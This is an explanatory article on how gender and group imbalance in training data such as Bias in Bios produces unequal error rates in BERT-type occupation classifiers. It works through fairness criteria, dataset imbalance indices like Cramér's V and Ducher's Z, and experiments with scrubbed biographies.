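# How imbalance in protected attributes changes the bias of language models and their components

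## Protected attributes, class labels and the parts of a language model

A protected attribute is a personal trait, such as gender or race, that should not change how a model treats people. The chapter *Classification* in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023) lists race, sex, religion, disability status and place of birth among the categories protected by United States law. The text that language models learn from often covers some groups much more than others. This imbalance can cause a model to make more mistakes about one group than another. It can also distort tests of the model, because the test data often have the same imbalance.

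The best-studied case is occupation classification, in which a model predicts a person's job from a short biography. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) gives the invented example of Nancy Lee, a registered nurse. The paper removes the sentence that names her job. The remaining text mentions a degree from Lehigh University and years of experience in weight loss surgery, patient support, education and diabetes. The model should predict "nurse" from these details, but the text also contains "Nancy" and "she". In the dataset built for this task, about 91% of the nurses are women and about 85% of the surgeons are men, according to *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022). A model trained on this dataset gets few examples of male nurses or female surgeons, so "she" becomes a useful clue to the job. The model may then mislabel a man with the same career as Nancy Lee.

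Deleting names and pronouns may not solve the problem. *Classification* explains that many features that each correlate only slightly with gender can together predict it well, so a model can recover gender from the remaining features.

### Four kinds of imbalance

"Imbalance" can refer to several different facts about a dataset. Here is a made-up collection of 1,000 biographies:

| Occupation | Women | Men | Total | Share of women |
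|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 300 | 300 | 600 | 50% |
| Surgeon | 45 | 255 | 300 | 15% |
| Nurse | 72 | 8 | 80 | 90% |
| Paralegal | 17 | 3 | 20 | 85% |
| All | 434 | 566 | 1,000 | 43% |

*Group imbalance* is the difference between the totals in the bottom row, 434 women and 566 men. *Class imbalance* is a difference in the number of examples per label, regardless of gender. Here there are 30 professors for every paralegal. *Within-class skew* is an unequal gender split inside one label, as among the nurses and surgeons but not the professors. The paralegals are both rare and mostly women. *An investigation of structures responsible for gender bias in BERT and DistilBERT* (Leteno, Gourru and colleagues, 2024) calls this combination *double imbalance*. In that paper's data, paralegals make up 0.44% of the entries, and 84.17% of them are women.

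Correcting one of these does not necessarily correct another. Adding 132 female professors to the table would bring the number of women up to 566 and end the group imbalance, but the nurses would be as skewed as before. A dataset in which men make up 80% of every occupation has a strong group imbalance and skew inside every label, but gender does not help predict occupation because the split is the same everywhere. Gender is informative when its share inside a label differs from its share elsewhere.

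Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, make this separation formal. They divide an input x into core features, which really bear on the label y, and attributes a, such as gender. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(y | x) = [P(core | y) / P(core)] × [P(a | y, core) / P(a | core)] × P(y)

where the vertical bar means "given". Class imbalance enters through the last factor, P(y), which is large for common labels. The middle factor compares how common the attribute is among people with the label and among everyone with the same core features. If we ignore the core features, the table puts this factor at 0.90/0.434, or about 2.1, for a woman and the label "nurse". For a man it is 0.10/0.566, or about 0.18. Yang and colleagues speak of a spurious correlation when an attribute and a label go together in the training data but not in the data on which people later use the model.

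*Fairness-aware Class Imbalanced Learning* (2021) observes that most work treats class imbalance and social bias as separate problems, and that standard methods for rare labels ignore the groups within each label. In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) vary class and group proportions together. They use one ratio for each, though finer indices of imbalance exist.

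### How a BERT-type model turns text into a label

Much of the research on where gender bias is located in a network uses BERT, a language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced at Google. The figures below are for its smaller standard version.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000, and places a special marker in front of them. It then converts each token, including the marker, into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. At this stage the vector reflects little more than the token itself and its position, so "support" has much the same vector in "patient support" as in "technical support".

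The vectors then pass through 12 layers in sequence. Each layer has 12 attention heads, 144 in all, which work in parallel to combine information from different tokens. For each pair of tokens, a head computes a weight from the similarity of their vectors. It then uses these weights to build a new vector for each token as a weighted average over all the tokens. In Nancy Lee's biography, one head might give "patient" a large weight in the new vector for "support", while another might connect "Nancy" with "she". Each head works on its own slice of the dimensions, and the layer joins the slices and sends the result through a small feed-forward network.

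After the last layer, the vector at the front marker serves as a summary of the whole text. Everything up to this point is the encoder. The classification layer multiplies the summary vector C by a table of weights W, with one row of 768 weights per label, and a standard function called softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

P(label | text) = softmax(C Wᵀ)

For 28 occupations this layer has 28 × 768 = 21,504 weights. The whole model has about 110 million parameters.

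Training happens in two stages. Pretraining selects 15% of the tokens, hides most of them, and adjusts the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides. The original BERT was also trained to predict whether one sentence follows another. Its pretraining text, which needed no hand labeling, consisted of 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. In fine-tuning, developers add a new classification layer and continue training on labeled examples, such as biographies with their occupations. This changes all the weights, including the encoder's. Gender imbalance can therefore enter through the pretraining text, the fine-tuning data, or both.

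In this field, a component is a part of the network that researchers can examine or alter on its own: a layer, an attention head, the whole encoder, or the classification layer. Tokens and vectors pass through the network, so they are not components. Ablation means switching off a component to see how the output changes. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT with half as many layers, trained to reproduce BERT's output probabilities. Generative models such as the GPT series also consist of layers and attention heads, but they predict the next token, and each token draws only on the tokens before it.

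### Bias in Bios and WinoBias

De-Arteaga and colleagues collected Bias in Bios from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched sixteen crawls from 2014 to 2018 for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, kept the 28 most frequent occupations, and removed duplicates. This left 397,340 English biographies with a median length of 72 tokens. Professors are the largest class, with 118,400 biographies, and rappers the smallest, with 1,406. Besides this strong class imbalance, many occupations are skewed by gender. In Orgad and Belinkov's counts, the share of women ranges from 9.69% among rappers to 92.84% among dietitians, though some occupations are close to even, such as physicians (49.37%) and journalists (49.51%). De-Arteaga and colleagues used 65% of the biographies for training, 10% for validation and 25% for testing, with the same mix of occupations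 in each part. Some later studies use a smaller version, such as Leteno and colleagues' version with 217,197 entries.

De-Arteaga and colleagues inferred gender from the pronouns in each biography rather than asking the people described. They consider the labels *likely* self-identified because people usually write such biographies about themselves in the third person, or someone who knows them does, though the researchers cannot be sure who wrote any given text. They also acknowledge that a binary label leaves out important aspects of gender and erases people who do not fit it. The biographies have no labels for race or class, so researchers cannot use the dataset as it stands to test whether a model treats Black women differently from white women. The people in it also do not represent the workforce as a whole, since not everyone has a biography online.

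In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) built WinoBias to test whether a model links pronouns to the right person equally well when the link follows an occupational stereotype and when it goes against one. The dataset has 3,160 sentences about people in 40 occupations. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek, Dockum and Sun, 2023) gives an example pair. "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" follows the stereotype, and changing "he" to "she" goes against it. The pronoun refers to the physician in both sentences.

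Like Bias in Bios, WinoBias treats gender as binary, and *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) adds that WinoBias's fixed list of 40 occupations restricts what it can test.

### Measures of unequal treatment

Let Y be a person's true label, Ŷ the model's output and G the person's gender, and take one occupation y at a time. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of a label's true members whom the model labels correctly. The TPR gap is the difference between women and men:

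TPR gap = P(Ŷ = y | Y = y, G = woman) − P(Ŷ = y | Y = y, G = man)

Suppose a model labels 70 of the women in the table above as nurses, 63 of them correctly, and labels 5 of the men as nurses, all correctly. It finds 63 of the 72 female nurses (87.5%) and 5 of the 8 male nurses (62.5%), so the gap is 25 percentage points in favour of women.

Precision starts from the model's output instead. It is the share of the people given a label who really belong to it:

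precision gap = P(Y = y | Ŷ = y, G = woman) − P(Y = y | Ŷ = y, G = man)

In the example, precision is 63/70, or 90%, for women and 100% for men, a gap of minus 10 points. The same predictions thus favour women by one measure and men by the other, because the model misses many male nurses but is right whenever it labels a man a nurse.

The equalized odds (EO) difference compares how often the model gives label y to women and to men who have the same true label:

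EO difference = | P(Ŷ = y | Y, G = woman) − P(Ŷ = y | Y, G = man) |

Zero is fair. Among true nurses the EO difference is the size of the TPR gap, 0.25 here. Among everyone else it is the gap in false positive rates: 7 of the 362 other women (1.9%) against none of the 558 other men, or 0.019. Full equalized odds requires both to be zero. Because the formula takes an absolute value, it does not show which group does worse. Leteno and colleagues derive a further number from it, the EO amplitude. They switch off attention heads in turn, compute the EO difference of a label each time, and subtract the lowest value from the highest:

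EO amplitude = max over heads (EO difference) − min over heads (EO difference)

These gaps are partial versions of more general criteria. Barocas and colleagues reduce the dozens of definitions in the literature to the following, each of which must hold for every label:

- **Independence:** the output does not depend on gender, P(Ŷ = y | G = woman) = P(Ŷ = y | G = man).
- **Separation:** the output does not depend on gender among people with the same true label, P(Ŷ | Y, G = woman) = P(Ŷ | Y, G = man).
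- **Sufficiency:** the true label does not depend on gender among people with the same output, P(Y | Ŷ, G = woman) = P(Y | Ŷ, G = man).

A TPR gap violates separation, and a precision gap violates sufficiency. A model that labelled every person in the table correctly would satisfy both but still fail independence, because it would label 17% of the women as nurses and only 1.4% of the men. Some people defend independence because they believe all groups have an equal claim to a resource such as a job. One objection is that a company would satisfy independence if it hired from both groups at the same rate, even if it chose carefully from one and carelessly from the other.

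Separation has critics too. When a label is more common in one group, even the best possible predictor will generally have unequal error rates, so forcing them to be equal makes its predictions worse for someone. Barocas and colleagues reply that the criterion draws attention to whom the errors harm. Sufficiency often holds roughly after ordinary training, provided the model can detect group membership, so meeting it is not much of an achievement. Brzezinski and colleagues point out that many fairness measures exclude one another, so a model that does well on one may have to do badly on another.

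Orgad and Belinkov summarize the gaps across all 28 occupations by adding them up or by computing the correlation between each occupation's gap and its share of women in the training data. For the general criteria, they sum Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far apart two probability distributions are. All these values also depend on the make-up of the test set. With eight male nurses in the test set, one changed prediction moves the men's TPR for that occupation by 12.5 percentage points.

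### Bias in outputs and bias in internal vectors

The measures defined so far all concern a model's outputs, and Orgad and Belinkov call such measures extrinsic. They capture harms such as that of a CV-screening system with a TPR gap in favour of men, which rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. Some extrinsic measures don't require correct answers. For example, a researcher can compare the probabilities that a language model gives to "he is an engineer" and "she is an engineer".

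Intrinsic measures are computed from the vectors inside the model. One family tests whether words such as "career" lie closer to male names than to female ones. Another uses a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict gender from the model's vectors. Gender extractability is how easily the probe can do this. Accuracy measures it imperfectly, partly because a probe can memorise its training examples, so some studies instead report compression, which is how much shorter a coded list of the people's genders becomes when the vectors are used to encode it. Higher compression means the vectors hold more gender information.

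It is harder to say what harm internal bias causes, because gender may be easy to read from the summary vector even when the classification layer gives it almost no weight. In that case, two people with the same career would get the same label regardless of gender. With a probe alone, researchers cannot distinguish this case from one in which gender drives the prediction. To do that, they have to change the vectors or switch off a component, then measure the outputs again.

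## How imbalance in a dataset is measured

Researchers usually measure imbalance from a table of counts, with one row per label and one column per group. Some indices use only the group totals, either for the whole dataset or for one label. Others compare the split between groups, such as the gender split, across labels. A dataset can have balanced totals even if the split differs greatly between labels, so whether it appears balanced can depend on the index.

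### Indices of group balance

Let F be the number of women and M the number of men, in a whole dataset or in one occupation. The simplest index divides the smaller number by the larger:

minority/majority ratio = min(F/M, M/F)

The ratio of the minority gender to the majority gender is 0 when one gender is absent and 1 when the numbers are equal. Leteno and colleagues calculate it for each occupation because the minority is male in some occupations and female in others. The ratio does not show which gender is the minority or how many people it is based on. One man and five women give the same value as 1,000 men and 5,000 women.

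The normalised difference is the gap between the share of women and the share of men:

normalised difference = |F − M| / (F + M)

An index of 0 means balance, and 1 means that one gender is absent. Without the absolute value, the index runs from −1 to 1, and its sign shows which gender is more common. *A Survey on Small Sample Imbalance Problem* (Zhao, Gui et al., 2025) lists this signed version as the imbalance coefficient.

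Brzezinski and colleagues use plain shares. For a dataset of n people with two labels and two groups, they define

imbalance ratio = P/n and group ratio = n_p/n

where P is the number of people with the positive label and n_p the number in the protected group. Both run from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means balance. The name "imbalance ratio" can mislead, because other papers use it for the largest group divided by the smallest, which runs from 1 to infinity, or for the inverse of that. A value of 0.5 therefore means perfect balance in one paper and a two-to-one majority in another.

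The Effective Number of Species comes from ecology, where it measures the diversity of an ecosystem. If p_g is the share of group g, then

Effective Number = exp(−Σ p_g ln p_g)

The expression in brackets is the Shannon entropy, which measures how uncertain we are about the group of a randomly chosen person. The exponential turns it into the number of equally large groups that would leave us just as uncertain. With two genders it runs from 1 to 2. Shannon Evenness divides the same entropy by its maximum:

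Shannon Evenness = (−Σ p_g ln p_g) / ln(number of groups present)

Evenness approaches 0 when one group dominates and reaches 1 when all the groups present are equal in size. It does not account for missing groups. For example, a dataset with equal numbers from two of five racial groups has an evenness of 1 but an Effective Number of 2 out of a possible 5.

The table applies these indices to two occupations in Leteno and colleagues' version of Bias in Bios.

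| | Paralegal | Professor |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all entries | 0.44% | 32.23% |
| Share of women (group ratio) | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Minority/majority ratio | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Normalised difference | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Effective Number | 1.55 | 1.99 |
| Shannon Evenness | 0.63 | 0.99 |

With two genders, the last four rows all depend only on how far the share of women is from 50%, so they rank occupations in the same order but on different scales. Paralegals include more than five women for every man, yet their Effective Number is 1.55, which may sound like mild imbalance. None of the four rows shows that paralegals are rare. The dataset contains about 70,000 professors but only about 956 paralegals, of whom about 150 are men. A researcher has to report the size of the label alongside its gender split to recognise double imbalance.

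### The link between group and label

Here is an invented set of 1,000 biographies in which the totals are misleading:

| Occupation | Women | Men | Total | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 59 | 531 | 590 | 10% |
| Nurse | 369 | 41 | 410 | 90% |
| All | 428 | 572 | 1,000 | 42.8% |

Guessing "nurse" for every woman and "surgeon" for every man in this dataset would be right 90% of the time. The dataset still looks close to balanced by its overall minority/majority ratio of 0.75 and its Effective Number of 1.98. Brzezinski and colleagues' two ratios, 0.59 for surgeons and 0.428 for women, are also near 0.5, and they would be the same with any number of female surgeons from 18 to 428.

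Cramér's V measures this link. It compares each count in the table with the count we would expect if gender and occupation were unrelated:

expected count = group total × label total / n

χ² = Σ (actual − expected)² / expected

V = √[ (χ²/n) / min(number of groups − 1, number of labels − 1) ]

V is 0 when every label has the same gender split and 1 when the link between gender and label is as strong as it can be. If gender and label were unrelated, the invented set would have about 252.5 female surgeons (428 × 590 / 1,000), but it has only 59. Each of the four cells differs from its expected count by about 193.5 people, which gives a χ² of about 632 and a V of √(632 / 1,000), or about 0.80.

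Normalised mutual information measures the same link with entropy. If p_gy is the share of people who belong to group g and have label y, then

NMI = [Σ p_gy ln(p_gy / (p_g p_y))] / [−Σ p_gy ln p_gy]

The numerator of normalized mutual information (NMI) measures how much knowing a person's gender reduces uncertainty about their occupation. NMI also runs from 0 to 1, but here it is about 0.36 for the same data that score 0.80 on the other index.

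Neither index shows which labels are skewed or towards whom, and V gives little weight to rare labels. With two genders its formula can be rewritten as

V² = Σ p_y (w_y − w)² / [w(1 − w)]

where p_y is the label's share of the dataset, w_y the share of women in that label and w the share of women overall. Each label counts in proportion to its size. Suppose that every occupation in Leteno and colleagues' data had equal numbers of women and men except the paralegals, who stayed 84.17% female. V would be only about 0.05.

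Local indices avoid this problem by giving a separate value for each combination of group and label. One is normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = ln(p_gy / (p_g p_y)) / (−ln p_gy)

Another is Ducher's Z, which for an overrepresented group is

Z = (p_gy − p_g p_y) / (min(p_g, p_y) − p_g p_y)

A similar formula covers underrepresented groups. NPMI and Z both range from −1, when a combination is as rare as possible, to 1, when it is as common as possible, and 0 means there is no link. For female paralegals in the example just given, NPMI is only 0.09 but Z is 0.68. When a label is smaller than the group, Z reduces to (w_y − w)/(1 − w), which does not depend on the label's size. This makes Z better suited to finding labels with double imbalance.

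### Choosing a small set of indices

Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023), in *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias*, compared 17 indices on 20 datasets of face images labelled with emotions. They call unequal group totals *representational bias* and a link between group and label *stereotypical bias*. They estimated each person's apparent age, race and gender with a trained model, FairFace, because most of the datasets had no demographic labels. They then ranked the datasets by each index and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

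Most indices of group balance were closely correlated, with an average correlation of 0.88, except the raw number of groups and the minority/majority ratio. The ratio gave high balance scores to datasets with only one group, because the largest and smallest groups were the same. Indices of the link between group and label were even more closely correlated, at 0.91 or higher. NPMI and Z ranked combinations of group and label almost identically (a correlation of 0.96), but their values differed. In one dataset, no "disgust" images and almost no "fear" images showed people aged 70 or over. NPMI was −1 for disgust but only −0.22 for fear, while Z was −1 for disgust and −0.9 for fear.

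Dominguez-Catena and colleagues conclude that four indices are enough:

- **Effective Number of Species** for overall group balance
- **Shannon Evenness** for the balance among the groups present
- **Cramér's V** for the link between group and label
- **Ducher's Z** for individual combinations

They prefer V to other measures partly because it has conventional thresholds. For two groups, they treat values below 0.1 as weak, below 0.3 as medium and below 0.5 as strong. The invented set's value of 0.80 is far above all three thresholds.

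The formulas use only counts, so they work equally well for biographies. The minority/majority ratio has the same weaknesses there, since they follow from the arithmetic. It is less certain that the indices will agree as closely. The image datasets in this comparison had at most seven emotion labels, and V never exceeded the medium range in any of them. Bias in Bios has four times as many labels, and some of them are much more skewed. For binary gender, Shannon Evenness gives no information beyond the Effective Number as long as both genders are present, so one of the two is enough.

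The pattern in the invented set also occurs in real data. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2024), in *Less can be more*, examined AffectNet, a collection of face images from the web. Women make up 50.5% of its 282,853 training images, and the Effective Number is almost exactly 2. But women make up 28% of the angry faces and 60% of the happy ones, and V is 0.19.

### Whether the indices predict unfairness

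An index is more useful if it warns of unequal treatment before anyone trains a model. Mecati, Vetrò and Torchiano (2022), in *Detecting Risk of Biased Output with Balance Measures*, tested this for four indices of group balance. Two of them were the minority/majority ratio and Shannon Evenness. The others, Gini and Simpson, start from Σ p_g², the probability that two randomly chosen people belong to the same group. For m groups,

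Gini = [m/(m − 1)] × (1 − Σ p_g²)

Simpson = [1/(m − 1)] × (1/Σ p_g² − 1)

All four indices run from 0 to 1, where 1 means balance. The researchers resampled five tabular datasets about credit, income and school grades to vary the proportions of women and men, producing 4,500 datasets. They trained a simple classifier, logistic regression, on each one and measured how far the classifier departed from independence, separation and sufficiency.

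Unfairness was generally highest when balance was very low. Mecati and colleagues suggest tentative danger thresholds of 0.5 for Shannon Evenness, 0.4 for Gini, 0.3 for Simpson and 0.15 for the ratio. With two groups, each threshold corresponds to a minority share of about 11% to 13%. However, the relationship was weak or absent in the two largest datasets, and unfairness sometimes rose again as the data approached perfect balance.

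These thresholds would miss both problems described above. The invented set easily passes all four, despite its strong link between gender and occupation. Even if applied within a single label, they would not flag the paralegals, about 16% of whom are men.

Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Heritage*, tested both kinds of index on face images. They built 66 training configurations from AffectNet for gender and for five racial groups, some with unequal group totals and some with skew inside one or two emotion labels. They trained an image classifier on each configuration three times. Cramér's V correlated with each of seven measures of unfairness at 0.53 to 0.70. The correlations for indices of overall group balance were all between -0.15 and 0.15.

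Part of this contrast comes from the design, because two of the three experiments varied the skew inside labels. In the one experiment that varied the group totals, the correlation between group balance and one measure of unfairness reached 0.83. Group balance can therefore predict unfairness when there is no skew inside the labels, although the effect on the model tends to be smaller. In *Less can be more*, removing every woman from the training data produced an average TPR gap of 6 percentage points against women, while removing women from the angry faces alone produced a gap of 44 points for that label.

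The same experiments show that V depends on label size. By the formula above, V is about 0.24 when the angry faces include no women. It is 0.56 when the happy faces, a much larger class, include no women. A low V for a whole dataset therefore does not rule out a large TPR gap for a rare occupation.

### More than two groups and intersections

With three or more groups, the indices no longer always agree on which dataset is more balanced. Groups of 450, 450 and 100 people have the same minority/majority ratio (0.22) as groups of 900, 200 and 200, because the ratio uses only the largest and smallest groups. The Effective Number uses all the groups, and is 2.58 for the first dataset and 2.29 for the second.

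More elaborate indices can mislead in other ways. Zhao, Gui and colleagues discuss one called imbalance degree, which depends heavily on how many groups fall below an equal share. It gives a higher imbalance score to groups of 1,000, 1,000 and 1,003, where two groups are slightly below an equal share, than to groups of 1, 1,000 and 1,000, where only one group is below it, though far below.

Equal shares may also be the wrong target, especially for attributes such as age. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023), in *DSAP*, compare a dataset with a reference population of the researcher's choice. If r_g is the share of group g in that population, then

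similarity = 1 − ½ Σ |p_g − r_g|

The similarity score is 1 when the dataset and the reference population have identical group shares, and 0 when they have no group in common. If 90% of the nurses in both were women, the nurses in the dataset would score 1, but a model could still use gender to predict who is a nurse. Matching a real population is therefore a different goal from removing the link between gender and label.

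A dataset can be balanced on each attribute but not on their combinations. Suppose it contains 500 Black men and 500 white women. Race and gender are each perfectly balanced, but there are no Black women or white men. A researcher can detect this by treating each combination as a separate group, which gives an Effective Number of 2 out of a possible 4, or by computing Cramér's V between race and gender, which is 1 here.

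Mecati, Torchiano and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Imbalance on Intersectional Protected Attributes and on Target Variable*, applied their four indices to combinations of sex and education among 29,655 credit card clients in Taiwan. Across many resampled versions of the data, lower balance among the eight combinations correlated moderately with greater unfairness. The balance of the separate attributes explained 94% of the variation in the combinations' balance when measured by the Gini index, but only 54% when measured by the minority/majority ratio. The unfairness of the combinations was harder to infer from the separate attributes, which explained 39% to 63% of it.

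They also tried including the outcome in the groups, so that women who defaulted on a payment formed one group and women who did not formed another. For sex and education separately, this made the indices better at predicting violations of sufficiency but worse at predicting violations of independence and separation. But such an index mixes class imbalance with within-class skew. Only 22% of the clients defaulted, so the combined groups would be unequal even if women and men defaulted at the same rate.

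A more basic obstacle is that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes, as Molina and Loiseau (2022) point out in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*. Ten attributes with two values each give 1,024 groups. Leteno and colleagues' data contain about 150 male paralegals. Dividing them among five racial groups would leave an average of 30 per group, and further dividing them into three age bands would leave an average of 10.

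### Counting gender in unlabelled text

All these indices require a group label for each person, which most text lacks. For faces, *DSAP* estimates the groups with an auxiliary model. For English text, a common substitute is to count feminine pronouns ("she", "her", "hers", "herself") and masculine pronouns ("he", "him", "his", "himself"), then use the totals as F and M in the formulas above. This gives a rough measure of group imbalance in the text as a whole.

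To measure skew for an occupation, the program counts how often the occupation word and a pronoun occur together, either in the same document or within a fixed number of words. The result needs a correction for how common the pronouns are overall. Let n(o, she) be the number of documents that contain both the occupation word o and a female pronoun, and n(she) the number that contain a female pronoun at all. Then

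association = ln{ [n(o, she) / n(o, he)] / [n(she) / n(he)] }

An association of zero means that the ratio of documents with female pronouns to documents with male pronouns is the same for the occupation as for the whole collection. Positive values indicate a link with women and negative values a link with men. Suppose 300 documents contain a female pronoun and 600 a male one. If "professor" occurs in 30 of the 300 and 60 of the 600, its association is zero, even though twice as many of its documents contain a male pronoun. If "nurse" occurs in 40 of the 300 and 10 of the 600, its association is ln 8, or about 2.1. The association has no upper or lower limit, is undefined if one of the counts is zero, and is unreliable for rare words.

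The most serious error is that a pronoun may refer to someone else. In "The surgeon thanked the nurse because she had stayed late", a simple count links "she" to both occupations. Suppose a fraction e of the pronouns found near an occupation word refer to other people, and a share q of those people are women. The measured share of women is then

measured share = (1 − e) × true share + e × q

If 90% of the nurses in a dataset are women, but 30% of the pronouns counted for nurses refer to other people, half of them women, the measured share of women among nurses is 78%. If the other people are mostly surgeons and only 10% of them are women, the measured share falls to 66%. These errors make the skew look smaller than it is. Counting only pronouns in the same sentence as the job removes some of the errors, but misses people whose job and pronoun are in different sentences. Researchers can check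 a sample by hand to estimate how many of the pronouns refer to other people and what share of those people are women.

Other errors come from ambiguous words. "Nurse" can be a verb, older texts use "he" for people in general, and "they" can refer to one person or several. Counting only pronouns misses names and words such as "actress", and first-person texts may contain no gendered pronoun for the writer. Copied pages count several times unless someone removes the duplicates. Biographies avoid some of these problems because each is mainly about one person, although "she" may still refer to a colleague or a patient.

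A wrongly assigned pronoun is an error in a count of how many of the nurses in a text are women, but not in a count of which words appear together in a language model's training data, because the words appear together whoever the pronoun refers to.

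## How skewed labels in fine-tuning data produce unequal error rates

In the invented set of 1,000 biographies, women make up 10% of the 590 surgeons and 90% of the 410 nurses. A model that learns these frequencies perfectly will still make more mistakes about female surgeons and male nurses than about male surgeons and female nurses, because it applies correct averages to people who differ from them. Bayes' rule shows how large the effect can be.

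### How a gender cue changes the odds

Suppose a biography contains a gender cue g, such as "she", and other content c, such as a degree or a list of duties. Assume for now that women and men in the same occupation write the same kinds of content. The log-odds of "surgeon" over "nurse" are then

log [P(surgeon | c, g) / P(nurse | c, g)] = log [P(surgeon) / P(nurse)] + log [P(c | surgeon) / P(c | nurse)] + log P(g | surgeon) − log P(g | nurse)

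The first logarithm on the right reflects class imbalance, the second reflects the evidence about the job itself, and the last two come from the gender split within each label.

This set has 1.44 surgeons for every nurse. The cue multiplies the odds of "surgeon" by 0.9/0.1 = 9 for a man and by 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 for a woman. If the content fits both jobs equally well, the odds of "surgeon" are about 13 to 1 for a man, or a probability of 93%, and 0.16 to 1 for a woman, or 14%. These probabilities match the counts in the set, where 531 of the 572 men and 59 of the 428 women are surgeons.

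If women made up 30% of the surgeons and 30% of the nurses, the gender terms would cancel and the cue would have no effect.

A classifier normally outputs the most probable label, so it labels a woman's biography "surgeon" only if the content favours surgery over nursing by more than about 6 to 1, but labels a man's biography "surgeon" unless the content favours nursing by more than 13 to 1. A biography that described twenty years of heart operations would be labelled "surgeon" for either a woman or a man, so the gap in error rates comes mainly from vague biographies.

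### Why training for accuracy rewards the cue

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to raise the probability that the model assigns to the true labels. Any clue that separates the labels helps with this, whether or not it is relevant to the task.

Suppose that 80% of the biographies contain enough detail to determine the occupation. The other 20% contain only a weak hint, which points to the right job four times out of five. Such a hint shifts the odds by a factor of 4, too little to outweigh the gender cue for either women or men. A model that uses gender will therefore label every woman with a vague biography a nurse and every man with a vague biography a surgeon.

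| | Model that ignores gender | Model that uses gender |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96% | 98% |
| Errors among all 1,000 people | 40 | 20 |
| Errors among the 59 female surgeons and 41 male nurses | 4 | 20 |
| TPR for male surgeons | 96% | 100% |
| TPR for female surgeons | 96% | 80% |

Using gender halves the number of errors, but all the remaining errors affect the 100 people whose gender is unusual for their job. A developer who looks only at accuracy would choose this model, despite its true positive rate (TPR) gap of 20 percentage points.

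Choosing the most probable label also exaggerates the skew. About 14% of the women with vague biographies are surgeons, but the model labels none of them as surgeons. Its probabilities for these women can be correct on average even though it mislabels every surgeon among them.

### The gaps in Bias in Bios

De-Arteaga and colleagues found this pattern in real biographies. They trained occupation classifiers on three representations of the text: a bag of words, which records only which words occur; the average of pretrained word vectors; and the output of a recurrent neural network, which processes the words in order and learns how much weight to give each one.

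For each classifier, they computed the TPR gap in all 28 occupations and correlated it with the occupation's share of women. They then repeated the experiment on "scrubbed" biographies, with first names, gendered pronouns and the titles "Mr", "Mrs" and "Ms" deleted. In a separate test of the classifiers trained on full text, they removed first names from the test biographies and swapped the other gender words, for example "he" for "she".

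| Representation | Correlation, full text | Correlation, scrubbed text | Predictions changed by the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 | 5.5% |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.86 | 0.71 | 12.2% |
| Recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 | 4.6% |

The larger the share of women in an occupation, the better the classifiers recognised women in that occupation compared with men. The correlations alone do not prove that gender words caused this, since women's and men's biographies could differ in content. Swapping the gender words gives stronger evidence because it leaves the content unchanged.

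Many of the affected people work in occupations that resemble another occupation with a different gender split. For instance, the bag-of-words classifier labelled some female rappers correctly only after the swap. It had originally labelled 14.7% of these women as models. Of the male paralegals it labelled correctly only after the swap, it had originally labelled 7.1% as attorneys.

Scrubbing narrowed the gaps and left overall accuracy roughly the same, so explicit gender words in this dataset contributed to the unequal treatment but added little to accuracy. Large gaps remained in some occupations, and the gaps still followed the gender split, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.74.

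### Gender cues that remain after scrubbing

Gender skew within the labels can turn an ordinary word into a clue about the job. Suppose "family" appears in 20% of women's biographies and 10% of men's, in both occupations. In the 90/10 set, it appears in 19% of the nurses' biographies and 11% of the surgeons'. Its presence lowers the odds of "surgeon" by a factor of 1.7, even though it is unrelated to the job among people of the same gender. Two such words that occur independently within each gender lower the odds by a factor of 2.8. With more of these words, the factor approaches 9, the value for a text that reveals outright that the person is a woman.

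De-Arteaga and colleagues measured how much gender information remained in the scrubbed biographies by training classifiers to predict gender from them. They used 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each of 21 occupations, so that occupation could not be used to predict gender. The bag-of-words classifier was right 65.5% of the time and the recurrent network 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The most useful words for the network were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female".

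The occupation classifier also gave more weight to "women" when De-Arteaga and colleagues trained it on scrubbed text, even for occupations with little or no gap in true positive rate (TPR). Relying on gendered words therefore does not always produce unequal error rates.

Scrubbing only the training data also risks leaving the model sensitive to the scrubbed words. A network trained on biographies without the word "she" still gave the word a lot of weight in test biographies. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this to the pretrained word vectors, which carry information about words missing from the training set.

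Some of the remaining differences may arise because women and men specialise in different parts of an occupation. If so, the assumption that they write the same kinds of content is false. A classifier that learned what surgeons do mostly from men's biographies could fail to label a woman in a less common specialty as a surgeon, even without detecting her gender.

In *Social Norm Bias*, Cheng, Mackey and colleagues (2021) looked for unequal treatment among women in the same occupation. They trained a model to score how closely each scrubbed biography resembled women's biographies, weighting the two genders equally in every occupation. In male-dominated occupations, the occupation classifiers tended to assign women a higher probability for their true job if their biographies read more like men's. Across occupations, the share of women correlated with the advantage of having a more feminine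 biography, at 0.80 for a bag-of-words classifier, 0.85 for one using averaged word vectors and 0.46 for a fine-tuned BERT.

These correlations stayed the same when Cheng and colleagues closed the TPR gap by setting separate decision thresholds for women and men. Separate thresholds change how many women receive a label, but not how the model ranks them. A model with no TPR gap can therefore still favor women who write like men.

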